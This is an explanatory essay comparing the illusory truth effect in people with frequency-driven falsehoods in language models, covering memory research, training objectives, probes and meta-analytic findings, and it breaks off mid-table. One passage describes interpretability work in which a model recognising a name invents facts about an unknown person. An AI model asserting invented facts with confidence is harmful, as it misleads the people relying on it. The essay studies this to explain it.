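# Fluency mistaken for truth in humans and in trained language models

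## What ease of processing, familiarity and knowledge mean for people and for language models

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, even with no new evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since 1977. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that people who read more than once that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots became more inclined to think it true, even if they could say, when asked, that the skirt is a kilt. In the standard experiment, described in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, people read one list of statements and then judge the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. The size of the effect is the difference between the truth ratings of the old and new statements.

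Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text in which some false statements appear far more often than others. Whether they mistake fluency for truth as people do depends on what counts as the same mistake, because the human effect involves several things that usually occur together and that experiments have had to separate.

### Fluency, familiarity, recollection and knowledge

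Fluency is the ease with which a person processes a statement. It can reflect merit, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But a claim also becomes easier to process, regardless of its merit, when the reader has encountered it before or when its letters stand out sharply from the background. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that this misleads people because they notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, and so treat the feeling as information about the claim.

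Familiarity is a signal that you have met something before, without details of when or where. Recollection is the retrieval of those details, including the source. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* retells the usual illustration, which comes from the psychologist George Mandler. You see a man on a bus and feel sure you have seen him before, but cannot place him, which is familiarity. If you then remember that he is the butcher from the supermarket, you have recollected him. According to *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory*, recollection brings back details of the original event that are absent from the present scene, such as the shop counter, whereas many theorists treat familiarity as a single strength that can be higher or lower.

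Is familiarity just a weak form of recollection? Yonelinas (2025), in *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, a memoir of three decades of work on the question, gives good reasons to think not. One of them is a measuring procedure that Larry Jacoby devised. Suppose people study words printed in red, and at the test must accept words that reappear in red but reject new words and any studied word that has turned green. They can accept a red word either because they recollect it (probability *R*) or because, failing that, it merely feels familiar (probability *F*). They will wrongly accept a green one only if it feels familiar and they do not recollect its colour. So:

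$$P(\text{accept red}) = R + (1-R)F, \qquad P(\text{accept green}) = (1-R)F$$

If someone accepts 70% of the red words and 30% of the green ones, subtracting gives an *R* of 0.4, and *F* is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. The calculation assumes that the two processes work independently. Critics have challenged this, but Yonelinas reports that people's own descriptions of what they remembered led to much the same estimates.

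The other reason comes from brain injuries. Yonelinas describes patients with damage largely confined to the hippocampus who lost recollection but kept familiarity. Patient NB had impaired familiarity but intact recollection after surgeons removed a neighbouring region, the left perirhinal cortex, to treat epilepsy. *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory* adds a second case like NB's, patient MH. The hippocampal patients in that study also did worse than healthy people on familiarity, so the two abilities don't divide neatly between the two regions, but a person can clearly have either recollection or familiarity without much of the other.

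Fluency and familiarity are harder to separate, because ease of processing is one of the things that makes something feel familiar. But a new sentence in crisp type is fluent but unfamiliar, while a well-known proverb in smudged handwriting is familiar but slow to read. *The Trajectory of Truth* treats fluency and familiarity as separate explanations of the illusory truth effect. People might believe a statement because they think they have read it before, or because it is easy to process and they mistake that ease for accuracy. On the fluency account, people who can see that repetition caused the ease may discount it as a sign of truth.

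Knowledge is stored information that lets a person answer a question correctly however it is worded. It doesn't require recollection: most people who know that Paris is the capital of France could not say when they learned it. It also doesn't require familiarity with a particular sentence. Someone who has never seen the sentence "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" can reject it on first reading because they know the Pacific is larger.

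People do confuse familiarity with knowledge, though. In four experiments with 773 people, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024), in *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, asked participants whether they had known each trivia statement before the study, not whether it was true. People claimed prior knowledge more often for statements they had seen a few minutes earlier. One experiment used only false statements, such as "Golf was originally called mintonette", and asked participants whether they had already known them to be false. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?*, reports that repetition slightly raised those claims too. So a repeated statement can as easily leave a person feeling "I knew that was false" as "I knew that was true".

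### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) gives a fuller account for readers with no background.

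Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text, one after another, gives the probability of the whole text. The product is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A text's log-probability is the sum of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, and a higher value means that the model gave the text a higher probability. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Longer texts nearly always score lower, so a fair comparison uses the average per token (here about −1.5). Perplexity, the measure of "surprise" that Serrano and colleagues explain, is the exponential of this average with its sign reversed.

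Log-probability is the nearest measurable stand-in for fluency in a model, and the choice has precedent. Serrano and colleagues write that for many years researchers thought language models were good for little besides estimating how fluent a text was. But log-probability is an imperfect stand-in. People process a repeated claim faster, whereas a standard model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for an expected token as for a surprising one, so it has no equivalent of saved effort. Log-probability also combines the effects of good grammar, common words, text copied from earlier in the prompt and real facts into a single number.

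Language models learn some facts because facts help them predict text. For example, "1501" and "1776" both fluently complete the sentence "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year", but a model can reliably predict the right one only if it has stored something about history during training. Truth and probability are therefore correlated. But pretraining, the first stage of training, doesn't reward truth as such. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the training text has no true/false labels and consists only of positive examples of fluent language. Developers do reward correct answers in later stages, but this only partly succeeds.

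Not every falsehood a language model produces is an example of the illusory truth effect. OpenAI describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different dates, all wrong, for the birthday of one of OpenAI's researchers. If repetition of a false date had caused the error, we would expect the same wrong date each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, attributes such errors to statistical pressure where a model cannot distinguish facts from incorrect statements, and to tests that reward guessing. That explanation covers errors that come from ignorance, whereas this report is about falsehoods that gain credibility because they are common.

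To look for a cause inside a model, researchers examine its hidden states. A model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which later layers build on. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect the hidden states for many true and false statements and fit the weights that best separate them. If the probe works on new statements, the hidden states contain information that correlates with truth in those examples. Only an experiment that changes the hidden states can show whether the model uses that information.

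Researchers can use the same tools to look for a familiarity signal, an internal quantity that tracks whether a name, topic or text was common in the training data. A model's "belief" is shorthand for its stable preference for one factual answer over the alternatives.

### Exposure in the prompt and exposure in training

A language model can encounter a statement in its prompt or in its training data. Text in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The model can use the exact wording and any label identifying the author while the text remains in the prompt, but it retains nothing from the text after the conversation ends. Training on a statement does change the weights. Afterwards the model no longer has the text itself, only parametric memory, the information stored in its weights, which may or may not include the statement's source.

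Prompt experiments and training experiments on language models both differ somewhat from experiments on people. A participant in a psychology experiment reads a statement once or a few times, minutes or weeks before the test, and can't look back at it. Prompt experiments match the small number of exposures, but the model can still access the earlier statements during the test. Training experiments remove that access, but they may need many more repetitions to have an effect, and they change the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. A result from one kind of model experiment does not necessarily hold in the other.

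### The familiarity of a name, a sentence and a claim

We also need to specify whether a name, a wording or a claim is familiar. Fazio and colleagues give the belief that vitamin C prevents the common cold as an example of a misconception that repetition may spread. The name "vitamin C" is common in almost any large body of text, so an invented sentence such as "Vitamin C was first sold in Reykjavik" contains a familiar name even though the sentence is unfamiliar. "Ascorbic acid keeps colds away" may also be an unfamiliar string of words, but it makes a familiar claim.

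Recognising a name can be enough to make a language model invent an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default, and a "known entities" feature that switches off this refusal for someone like the basketball player Michael Jordan. The model declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. But when the model recognises a name and knows nothing else about the person, the feature can still activate, and the model then invents an answer. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, sorted names into "known" and "unknown" by how accurately a model answered questions about them, such as an athlete's birthplace or teams. This measures knowledge rather than familiarity, since a model may answer poorly about a name that is common in its training text.

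A language model can also reproduce a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of them, and tested the models on the other half. With only one fixed biography per person, the models could recite the text but answer almost none of the questions. Accuracy rose sharply when the training data contained several rewordings of each biography or shuffled its sentences. Probes traced the difference to where a model stored a person's details. With varied wording, they were in the hidden states at the person's name, but with a single wording they were spread across the passage. An earlier paper, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), also distinguished memorising a statement's wording from memorising a fact in a form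 that different queries can retrieve.

Familiarity with a claim is closer to knowledge than familiarity with its wording or the names in it, because it survives rewording. It still isn't knowledge, because a model trained on many versions of a false claim about vitamin C could answer every question about that claim consistently and wrongly. If repeating a statement raises its rated truth, experimenters should therefore test paraphrases and new claims about the same names before deciding whether the wording, the names or the claim has become familiar.

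### A working test for a comparable failure

Comparisons between models and people often rest on similarities in their output. *CogBias* (2026), for instance, likens the illusory truth effect to models' high confidence in false information that appeared often in their training data. Several mechanisms could produce this resemblance, and there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a model has the human failure or only something that looks like it. The four requirements below are a working test that most single studies could not satisfy.

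1. *Exposure without new evidence raises judged truth.* The repetitions must add no argument and no independent witness, and the study needs a comparison with statements that the model has not met. It also needs a measure of judged truth that is separate from its measure of fluency. Training on a sentence raises that sentence's log-probability by design, so a rise in log-probability cannot by itself show that the model now treats the sentence as true. A rating, or an answer to a reworded question, is better evidence.

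2. *The rise is specific to truth.* Earlier exposure can also make people like things more or think them more important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, checked for this by having models rate statements for importance, sentiment and interest as well as truth, after a simulated news feed had repeated some of them. If every rating goes up, the model may just be giving higher numbers to whatever it has met. Most studies of people skip this check, as Bouleimen and colleagues point out, so the human effect itself is less firmly tied to truth than its name suggests.

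3. *An internal familiarity signal carries the effect.* A model might rate a repeated statement as truer because it takes the repetition as a hint about what the user wants to hear, or as a sign that many people agree. To rule this out, researchers have to find a signal that rises with exposure, then turn it down and see whether the extra credit disappears. Anthropic did something of this kind for names: with the "known answer" features artificially switched on, the model asserted that Michael Batkin plays chess.

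4. *The model relies on the signal even where it has knowledge or source information that would correct it.* Going by familiarity when one has nothing else to go on may be a sensible guess. The sari example is striking because the people concerned had the answer. How often people really do override what they know is in dispute: *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports new experiments in which a model of judgement that puts knowledge first, with fluency filling the gaps, did better than the reverse order that Fazio and colleagues had favoured. For a language model, an experimenter can record its answer to the plain question beforehand, repeat the falsehood (with a label marking the source as unreliable, in some versions), and then put both the question and the truth rating to it again. If the rating climbs while the answer stays right, the model is in the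 position of the person who can name the kilt.

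## Why ease of processing can be a reasonable guide to truth

Someone who knows that a Scottish pleated skirt is called a kilt can judge a claim about its name without relying on familiarity. But most people who meet an obscure claim about the height of a pyramid have nothing better to go on, and trusting the claim because it seems familiar may be a good bet. How good a bet it is depends on why repetition affects judgement and on how often the claims people meet are true.

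### Three explanations of the effect

The most widely accepted explanation is processing fluency. If people take ease as a sign of truth, anything that makes a statement easier to read should make it seem truer, even without repetition. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates statements of the form "City A is in Country B" in colours that contrasted either strongly or moderately with a white screen. The students judged more statements true when the contrast was strong. Rhyme also makes statements seem truer. In an experiment described in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010), people were more willing to accept that birds of a feather "flock together" than that they "flock conjointly". Colour contrast has an especially strong effect when an easy statement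 follows several harder ones, so people may be responding to ease they did not expect.

A simpler explanation, which can account for only part of the effect, is that people recognise the statement and treat the earlier encounter as confirmation. If that were the only cause, judged truth would rise only for statements that people think they have met, and telling them that they had met one would be enough to raise it. Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach, in *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, found that telling people a statement had been repeated did raise its judged truth, though less than real repetition did. But people also rate repeated statements as truer when they fail to recognise them. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, therefore treat the effect as having two sources, deliberate recollection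 and automatic fluency, and use a statistical model to estimate them separately.

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that people judge a statement by whether its elements have coherent references in memory, and that repetition links those references together. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, illustrate this with the claim that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. Most readers already connect "Pan-American Highway" with "road" but not with "longest", and reading the sentence creates that link. Unlike an explanation based on recognition, the referential theory predicts that a new statement should gain credibility if it shares references with earlier ones, and that repetition should not make a statement more credible if its elements don't cohere. Unkelbach and Rom report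 support for the first prediction and constructed a test of conditions in which repetition should have no effect.

The referential theory is partly compatible with the fluency account. Coherent links may make a repeated statement easy to process, and the two accounts predict the same result for paraphrased statements.

*Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* (Mikell and Powell, 2022) reports a result that is harder to explain by either fluency or recognition. People rated statements in a true/false quiz, including the falsehood that no US astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Those who had seen this falsehood went on to give slightly lower ratings to the true statement that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003, although familiarity with the topic should have raised those ratings. The evidence is uneven. The effect of a falsehood's implications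 was barely distinguishable from zero in the first experiment and clearer in the second, and the main test in the first experiment found no rise in ratings of the repeated falsehoods themselves.

*Illusory implications* (2025) discusses an explanation that would fit this result, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people at first believe any idea they entertain and must then "unbelieve" it. The referential theory might also explain it, since the false premise leaves something in memory that conflicts with the true statement. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* adds support for the referential theory. It found that people judged conclusions to be truer when they could draw them from earlier statements, even if the inference was invalid.

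### When ease is a reliable cue

Reber and Unkelbach ask whether people are entitled to use fluency in this way. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it yields true beliefs often enough, and they set "often enough" at better than chance. Write *T* for "the statement is true" and *E* for "it feels easy". Bayes' theorem gives:

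$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E\mid T)\,P(T)+P(E\mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)}$$

If exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process, then among statements you have met before, the probability of feeling easy is the same for true ones, *P(E | T)*, as for false ones, *P(E | not T)*. These two terms cancel in Bayes' theorem, which leaves *P(T | E) = P(T)*. If 90% of the statements you have met were true, a statement that feels easy because you have met it has a 90% chance of being true.

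The cancellation also shows that ease doesn't help you tell which of the statements you have met are true. Ease is evidence only that you have met a statement, and the conclusion that it is true depends on most of the statements you have met being true. One reviewer of the paper tried the calculation with all possible statements instead, assuming that one in 1,000 is true and that a third of the true ones feel easy, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. Ease is then strong evidence, raising the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, but the statement is still probably false.

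People also use the cue rather weakly. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged about 59% of the statements they had read half an hour earlier to be true. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60% and assume that 90% of familiar statements are true. They calculate that people would then judge 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%, of familiar statements correctly. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but someone who called every familiar statement true would be right 90% of the time.

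There are some reasons to expect that most of the statements people encounter are true. A pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so the true figure should come up most often unless a particular error spreads. Speakers also mostly say what they believe. The direct evidence is thin, though. Reber and Unkelbach cite the low error rates of encyclopedias, including a comparison of cancer information in which fewer than 2% of statements were inaccurate. But a cancer encyclopedia is very different from an advertisement or a political campaign, both of which they name as exceptions because the people who run them choose what to repeat.

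There is also a problem with how people could learn that ease goes with truth. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments in which 712 people found true statements easier to read than false ones, but the difference disappeared for statements whose truth they didn't know. So people can observe from their own experience only that ease goes with what they already believe. Someone with many false beliefs could learn the same rule and apply it just as confidently.

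### Reversing the effect

If people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. In the training phase of his second experiment, people judged obviously true or false claims, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. For one group, every true claim appeared in low contrast and every false one in high contrast. Everyone then judged obscure claims, such as one about whether cactuses can reproduce by parthenogenesis, and the people in this group called the hard-to-read ones true more often. A third experiment trained people on contrast but tested them with repetition. The reversal carried over, and new statements seemed truer than repeated ones.

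A short training session can teach people to distrust high-contrast statements, which are easier to read, so the link between ease and truth isn't fixed. This doesn't prove that people learned the usual link from experience, since training can override a tendency whatever its origin. The effect of repetition also seems harder to reverse than the effect of contrast. When both varied in the same final test, people who had learned to distrust high contrast still found repeated statements more believable.

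The question people are answering matters as well. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, compared three accounts of what fluency does. If ease is simply pleasant, repetition should raise judgements of truth but not of fakery. If ease amplifies any judgement, repetition should raise both, and judgements of falsehood too. If people interpret ease according to context, it could signal truth in general but fakery on social media, where many people expect fake stories to spread widely. In the larger of two experiments on fakery, 152 people judged whether statements had been used as fake news on social media, and said yes to 56% of the repeated ones and 41% of the new ones. In a third experiment, 200 people judged statements without that context:

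| Question | "Yes" to repeated statements | "Yes" to new statements |
|---|---|---|
| Has it been used as fake news on social media? | 56% | 41% |
| Is it true? | 69% | 51% |
| Is it false? | 40% | 48% |

Only the contextual account fits all three rows. The first question is awkward, however, because it covers both whether a statement is fake and whether it has circulated. A sense of having seen the statement before is a fair reason to think it has circulated.

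### Counting one report twice

So far a familiar statement has counted as familiar however many times, or from however many people, someone has heard it. To see what repetition is worth as evidence, suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before you hear anything, and that each source reports correctly 70% of the time. One report in favour gives a probability of 0.70. A second, independent report raises it to about 0.845, but a copy of the first leaves it at 0.70:

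$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 0.845,\qquad \frac{0.7\times 1}{0.7\times 1+0.3\times 1}=0.70$$

The second fraction contains 1s because a pure copy repeats the report whether or not the claim is true. Someone who hears the same report five times and mistakenly treats the copies as five independent witnesses will arrive at a probability of about 0.986.

Real cases often fall between independent reports and pure copies. If there is an even chance that the second source merely copied the first, the two reports together justify a probability of about 0.75. A copy can also add some evidence if the copier checks the claim first. If copiers pass on 60% of true claims but only 40% of false ones, a copy raises the probability from 0.70 to about 0.78.

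People seem poor at making these distinctions when they meet a claim at separate times. In three experiments with 718 Americans, Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, showed news headlines several times, varying the wording, the number of people sharing them, or both. Participants believed repeated headlines more than new ones, and it made no difference whether one person had shared a headline three times or three people had shared it once each. This may be partly reasonable, because three people who share an identical headline may well have copied it from one place. But the third experiment combined different wordings with different sharers, which looks more like independent reporting, and this did not increase belief any further, so the feeling of ease does not appear to reflect how many sources a claim has.

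### Why training on text makes frequency count

The training objective of a language model gives a more exact version of the same problem. Suppose that a particular stretch of text occurs *N* times in the training data, and that the token *y* comes next in *n(y)* of them. The model gives *y* the probability *q(y)*. The training loss, which the procedure tries to make as small as possible, is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens that actually came next:

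$$L=-\sum_y n(y)\log q(y)=N\left[H(\hat p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,q)\right],\qquad \hat p(y)=\frac{n(y)}{N}$$

The model can't change *H*, the entropy of the observed frequencies. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q(y) = n(y)/N*, so the best possible prediction matches the frequencies in the text. The formula has no term for whether a continuation is true or for how many independent authors wrote it.

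In an invented example, ten authors independently complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is". Nine write "Canberra" and one writes "Sydney", but 90 websites then copy the wrong answer. A model trained on all 100 texts has the lowest loss when it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.91. A reader who knew about the copying would count nine answers against one. If the two cities are the only candidates and equally likely at the start, and each author is right 70% of the time, the probability of "Canberra" is about 0.999. Developers usually remove exact duplicates before training, which helps in this case but not with reworded copies.

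0.91 is a correct forecast of what the next website will print. It becomes a mistake only when someone, or a later step in the model's own processing, treats it as the probability that Sydney is the capital. A person uses fluency as a cue to something else, whereas a model in pretraining is trained to estimate the probability of the text itself. The derivation explains why common falsehoods will be probable outputs, but not whether a model judges them to be true.

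The formula also describes an ideal. A real model has limited capacity and never reaches the minimum exactly. Most long stretches of text occur only once in its training data, so the model has to generalise from other text to predict what follows them. The formula does not determine what the model will learn in order to generalise.

### Why training on text also rewards facts

A language model can predict text better if it learns what kind of document the text comes from. Suppose half the documents answering some question are reference works, which are right 95% of the time, and the other half are forum posts, which are right 40% of the time. If the model can't tell them apart, it does best by giving the right answer a probability of 0.675 in every document, for an average loss of 0.631 per answer. Learning to distinguish them lets it use 0.95 for reference works and 0.40 for forum posts,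 which lowers the average loss to 0.436. To do this, the model has to store both the right answer and the popular wrong one, along with some indication of where each belongs. Which answer it then gives may depend on whether the prompt resembles a reference work or a forum post.

Storing facts also helps a model because so much other text depends on them. A model that has stored Canberra as Australia's capital can better predict sentences about embassies, parliamentary sittings and civil servants' commutes, while storing "Sydney" helps it predict little beyond the copied sentence. This is close to Reber and Unkelbach's point that true statements fit together. It also agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models could use a fact in new questions once they had seen it in varied wording.

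But coherence does not guarantee truth. Astrology has its own consistent vocabulary of signs, elements and ruling planets, and learning that Aries is a fire sign ruled by Mars helps a model predict a lot of text. The training objective rewards this knowledge just as it rewards knowledge of chemistry. The model has to learn any distinction between the two from other text, such as sceptical articles, or from later training that rewards correct answers.

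Frequency should therefore mislead a model most when the false version of a claim is the more common one in every kind of document that mentions the subject, and little else depends on the true version. A misattributed quotation can meet both conditions. Thousands of pages, in both reference works and forums, may credit a remark to Einstein, and almost no other sentence becomes harder to predict if he never said it.

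## Experiments on people: how repetition changes judgements of truth

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the first experiment on the illusory truth effect in 1977. Participants rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, as described in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021). Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In the later sessions, half of the statements were repeated and half were new. Ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, by about as much for false statements as for true ones.

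Most later experiments use the standard two-list design. In the exposure phase, people read the first list while doing a task that doesn't involve judging truth, such as rating how interesting each statement is. They give their truth ratings either immediately afterwards or after a delay of up to several months. Researchers usually choose obscure statements, so that the ratings can rise or fall. *The Trajectory of Truth* used only statements that people in a pretest had rated, on average, close to the middle of the scale. Researchers also swap the lists between participants, so that each statement is old for some people and new for others. Otherwise the old statements might get higher ratings just because they happened to be more believable.

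In this design, the experimenter controls how often people see a statement and records how true they rate it. The experimenter infers, but doesn't measure, the fluency or familiarity that links the two. Researchers rarely ask people about the feeling of ease because, as *The Trajectory of Truth* explains, it lies at the edge of awareness. Exposure therefore stands in for both fluency and familiarity, and a standard experiment can't show which raised the rating.

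### The size of the effect

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, published in February 2026, combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimates the effect at a Hedges' *g* of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' *g* is the difference between the average ratings of old and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an old statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

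The estimate already corrects for missing studies, and there are good reasons to think some are missing. An earlier review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result. The results of small studies should also scatter evenly around the true value, but in this literature many small studies report large effects and few report no effect. The meta-analysis corrects for this by estimating how results change with a study's precision and projecting what a perfectly precise study would find.

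This kind of correction is less accurate when studies differ a lot, as these do. Many papers also left out figures that the calculation needs, including the standard deviation for 136 of the 366 effects, and different ways of filling the gaps gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.44. Most of the studies had no preregistered plan, though studies with a low risk of bias did not find reliably different effects. The effect is very unlikely to be a product of selective publication, but its size is less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests.

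The average also hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Kind of experiment | Effect (*g*) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Passive reading at exposure | 0.47 | 73 |
| Unrelated task at exposure | 0.42 | 213 |
| Truth judgement at exposure | 0.10 | 78 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 81 |
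| Same wording at test | 0.36 | 350 |
| Reworded at test | 0.63 | 16 |

These figures don't adjust for other differences between the studies. After adjustment, headlines still produced a smaller effect than ordinary statements, and judging truth at exposure still reduced the effect sharply. Neither the truth of the statements nor rewording them made a reliable difference. The rewording result rests on only 16 effects, but it suggests that repeating a claim can make it more credible even when the wording changes. In a few studies, feedback that a statement was false, or signs that its source was unreliable, reversed the effect. Simple "false" labels had no reliable influence in the meta-analysis.

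### More exposures and longer delays

The meta-analysis leaves out experiments that showed people a statement several times before the test. Hassan and Barber ran two of these. Participants rated how interesting they found trivia statements, some of which came up again and again, and a week later rated their truth on a six-point scale. The average truth ratings were:

| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
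|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Experiment 2 (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first exposure raised truth ratings more than the next eight combined, and ratings did not rise reliably beyond nine exposures. Hassan and Barber conclude that perceived truth grows logarithmically with repetition. A logarithmic curve did fit better than a straight line, but the ratings seem to flatten even faster than that curve predicts. Hassan and Barber added one to each exposure count, since zero has no logarithm, so going from no exposures to one is one doubling. In the second experiment, this added 0.62 points. Going from one exposure to 27 is nearly four more doublings, which at the same rate would add about 2.4 points and push the average past the top of the scale, but it added only 0.61.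 The experiments are therefore better evidence for diminishing returns than for any particular curve. Hassan and Barber also used only true statements and didn't check which ones people already knew.

Repetition can backfire when people suspect it is meant to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which Koch and Zerback put the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty into a newspaper interview up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which worked against this effect.

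The effect fades with time, though not completely. *The Trajectory of Truth* is a Registered Report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before anyone collected the data. Its 567 participants sorted statements by topic, then rated the truth of different subsets of them immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. They rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale at first, then by 0.39, 0.27 and finally 0.14. The gap shrank because ratings of the repeated statements fell, while ratings of new ones barely changed.

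Fluency and familiarity should both fade with time after an exposure, so either could explain this decline. Another theory predicts that the effect should grow, because people forget they came across the statement in an experiment and start to credit it to a better source. If that happened here, the loss of fluency or familiarity outweighed it. The meta-analysis found no steady decline with delay, but it compared different studies with different tasks, whereas *The Trajectory of Truth* compared the same people at each interval. Procedure clearly matters, since one exposure in Hassan and Barber's experiments still raised truth ratings by 0.5 to 0.6 points after a week, about twice the figure in *The Trajectory of Truth*, even though Hassan and Barber used a shorter scale.

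### Ease without repetition

Because repetition makes a statement both easier to process and more familiar, researchers have looked for ways to change only the ease. The clearest case is Reber and Schwarz's experiment, which varied print contrast. Hassan and Barber cite a similar result for speech, where listeners believed statements more when the voice was easy to understand. *Illusory implications* adds that people rate statements as truer when they can easily retrieve them from memory, and prefer trivia answers whose concepts an experimenter has just brought to mind.

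Ease of processing is therefore enough to make people judge a statement as truer, even if they haven't seen it before. Repetition could also work in other ways, such as by leading people to recognise a statement or link its elements in memory.

### Absurd statements

Findings differ on whether repetition makes a statement such as "The earth is a perfect square" seem truer. *The illusory truth effect*, a review by Udry and Barber (2024), concludes that repetition increases belief even in implausible claims, while the 2026 meta-analysis notes that this effect has not been reliable for extremely implausible ones.

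The disagreement may come partly from the way people answer. Suppose that people's sense of how plausible a statement is varies along a bell curve, and that they say "true" when it passes some threshold. Suppose also that repetition raises this sense by a fifth of a standard deviation for every statement. If half of people believe a statement when it is new, repetition will raise that share to about 58%, but if only 2% believe it at first, the share will rise to just 3.2%. An experimenter could easily miss the smaller increase and conclude that repetition has no effect on absurd statements.

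Fazio and two colleagues first used a simulation to show that if repetition boosts belief in every statement equally, the visible effect should be largest for statements that about 50% of people believe. They then had 503 people judge 80 statements that ranged from the absurd to the obvious, and the effect was largest for statements that about 53% believed. In *Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth*, Aktepe and Heck (2024) turned the simulation into a formal model and tested four versions of it on data from two earlier studies. They found that an equal boost may explain why the visible effect varies with plausibility, although the results differed between the two studies.

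### Does knowledge protect people?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repetition raised the rated truth of falsehoods even when people knew enough to reject them. Fazio and colleagues identified known statements in two ways, from published norms of what most people know and from a test of each participant's own knowledge at the end, and found the effect by both measures. This challenged early researchers' assumption that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

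To find out how this happens, they compared two models of a single true-or-false judgement, each with three probabilities. *K* is the chance that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* is the chance that they answer "true" because the statement feels easy, and *G* is the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on.

In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and turn to ease, and then to guessing, only if the search fails:

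$$P(\text{“true”}\mid\text{true statement})=K+(1-K)b,\qquad P(\text{“true”}\mid\text{false statement})=(1-K)b$$

where *b* = *F* + (1 − *F*)*G*. In the fluency-first model, people who find the statement easy answer "true" at once and never consult what they know:

$$P(\text{“true”}\mid\text{true statement})=F+(1-F)\left[K+(1-K)G\right]$$

$$P(\text{“true”}\mid\text{false statement})=F+(1-F)(1-K)G$$

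Suppose that people retrieve what they know 80% of the time, guess "true" half the time, and rely on ease for none of the new statements but 20% of the repeated ones. The two models then predict these rates of answering "true":

| Statement | New, either model | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
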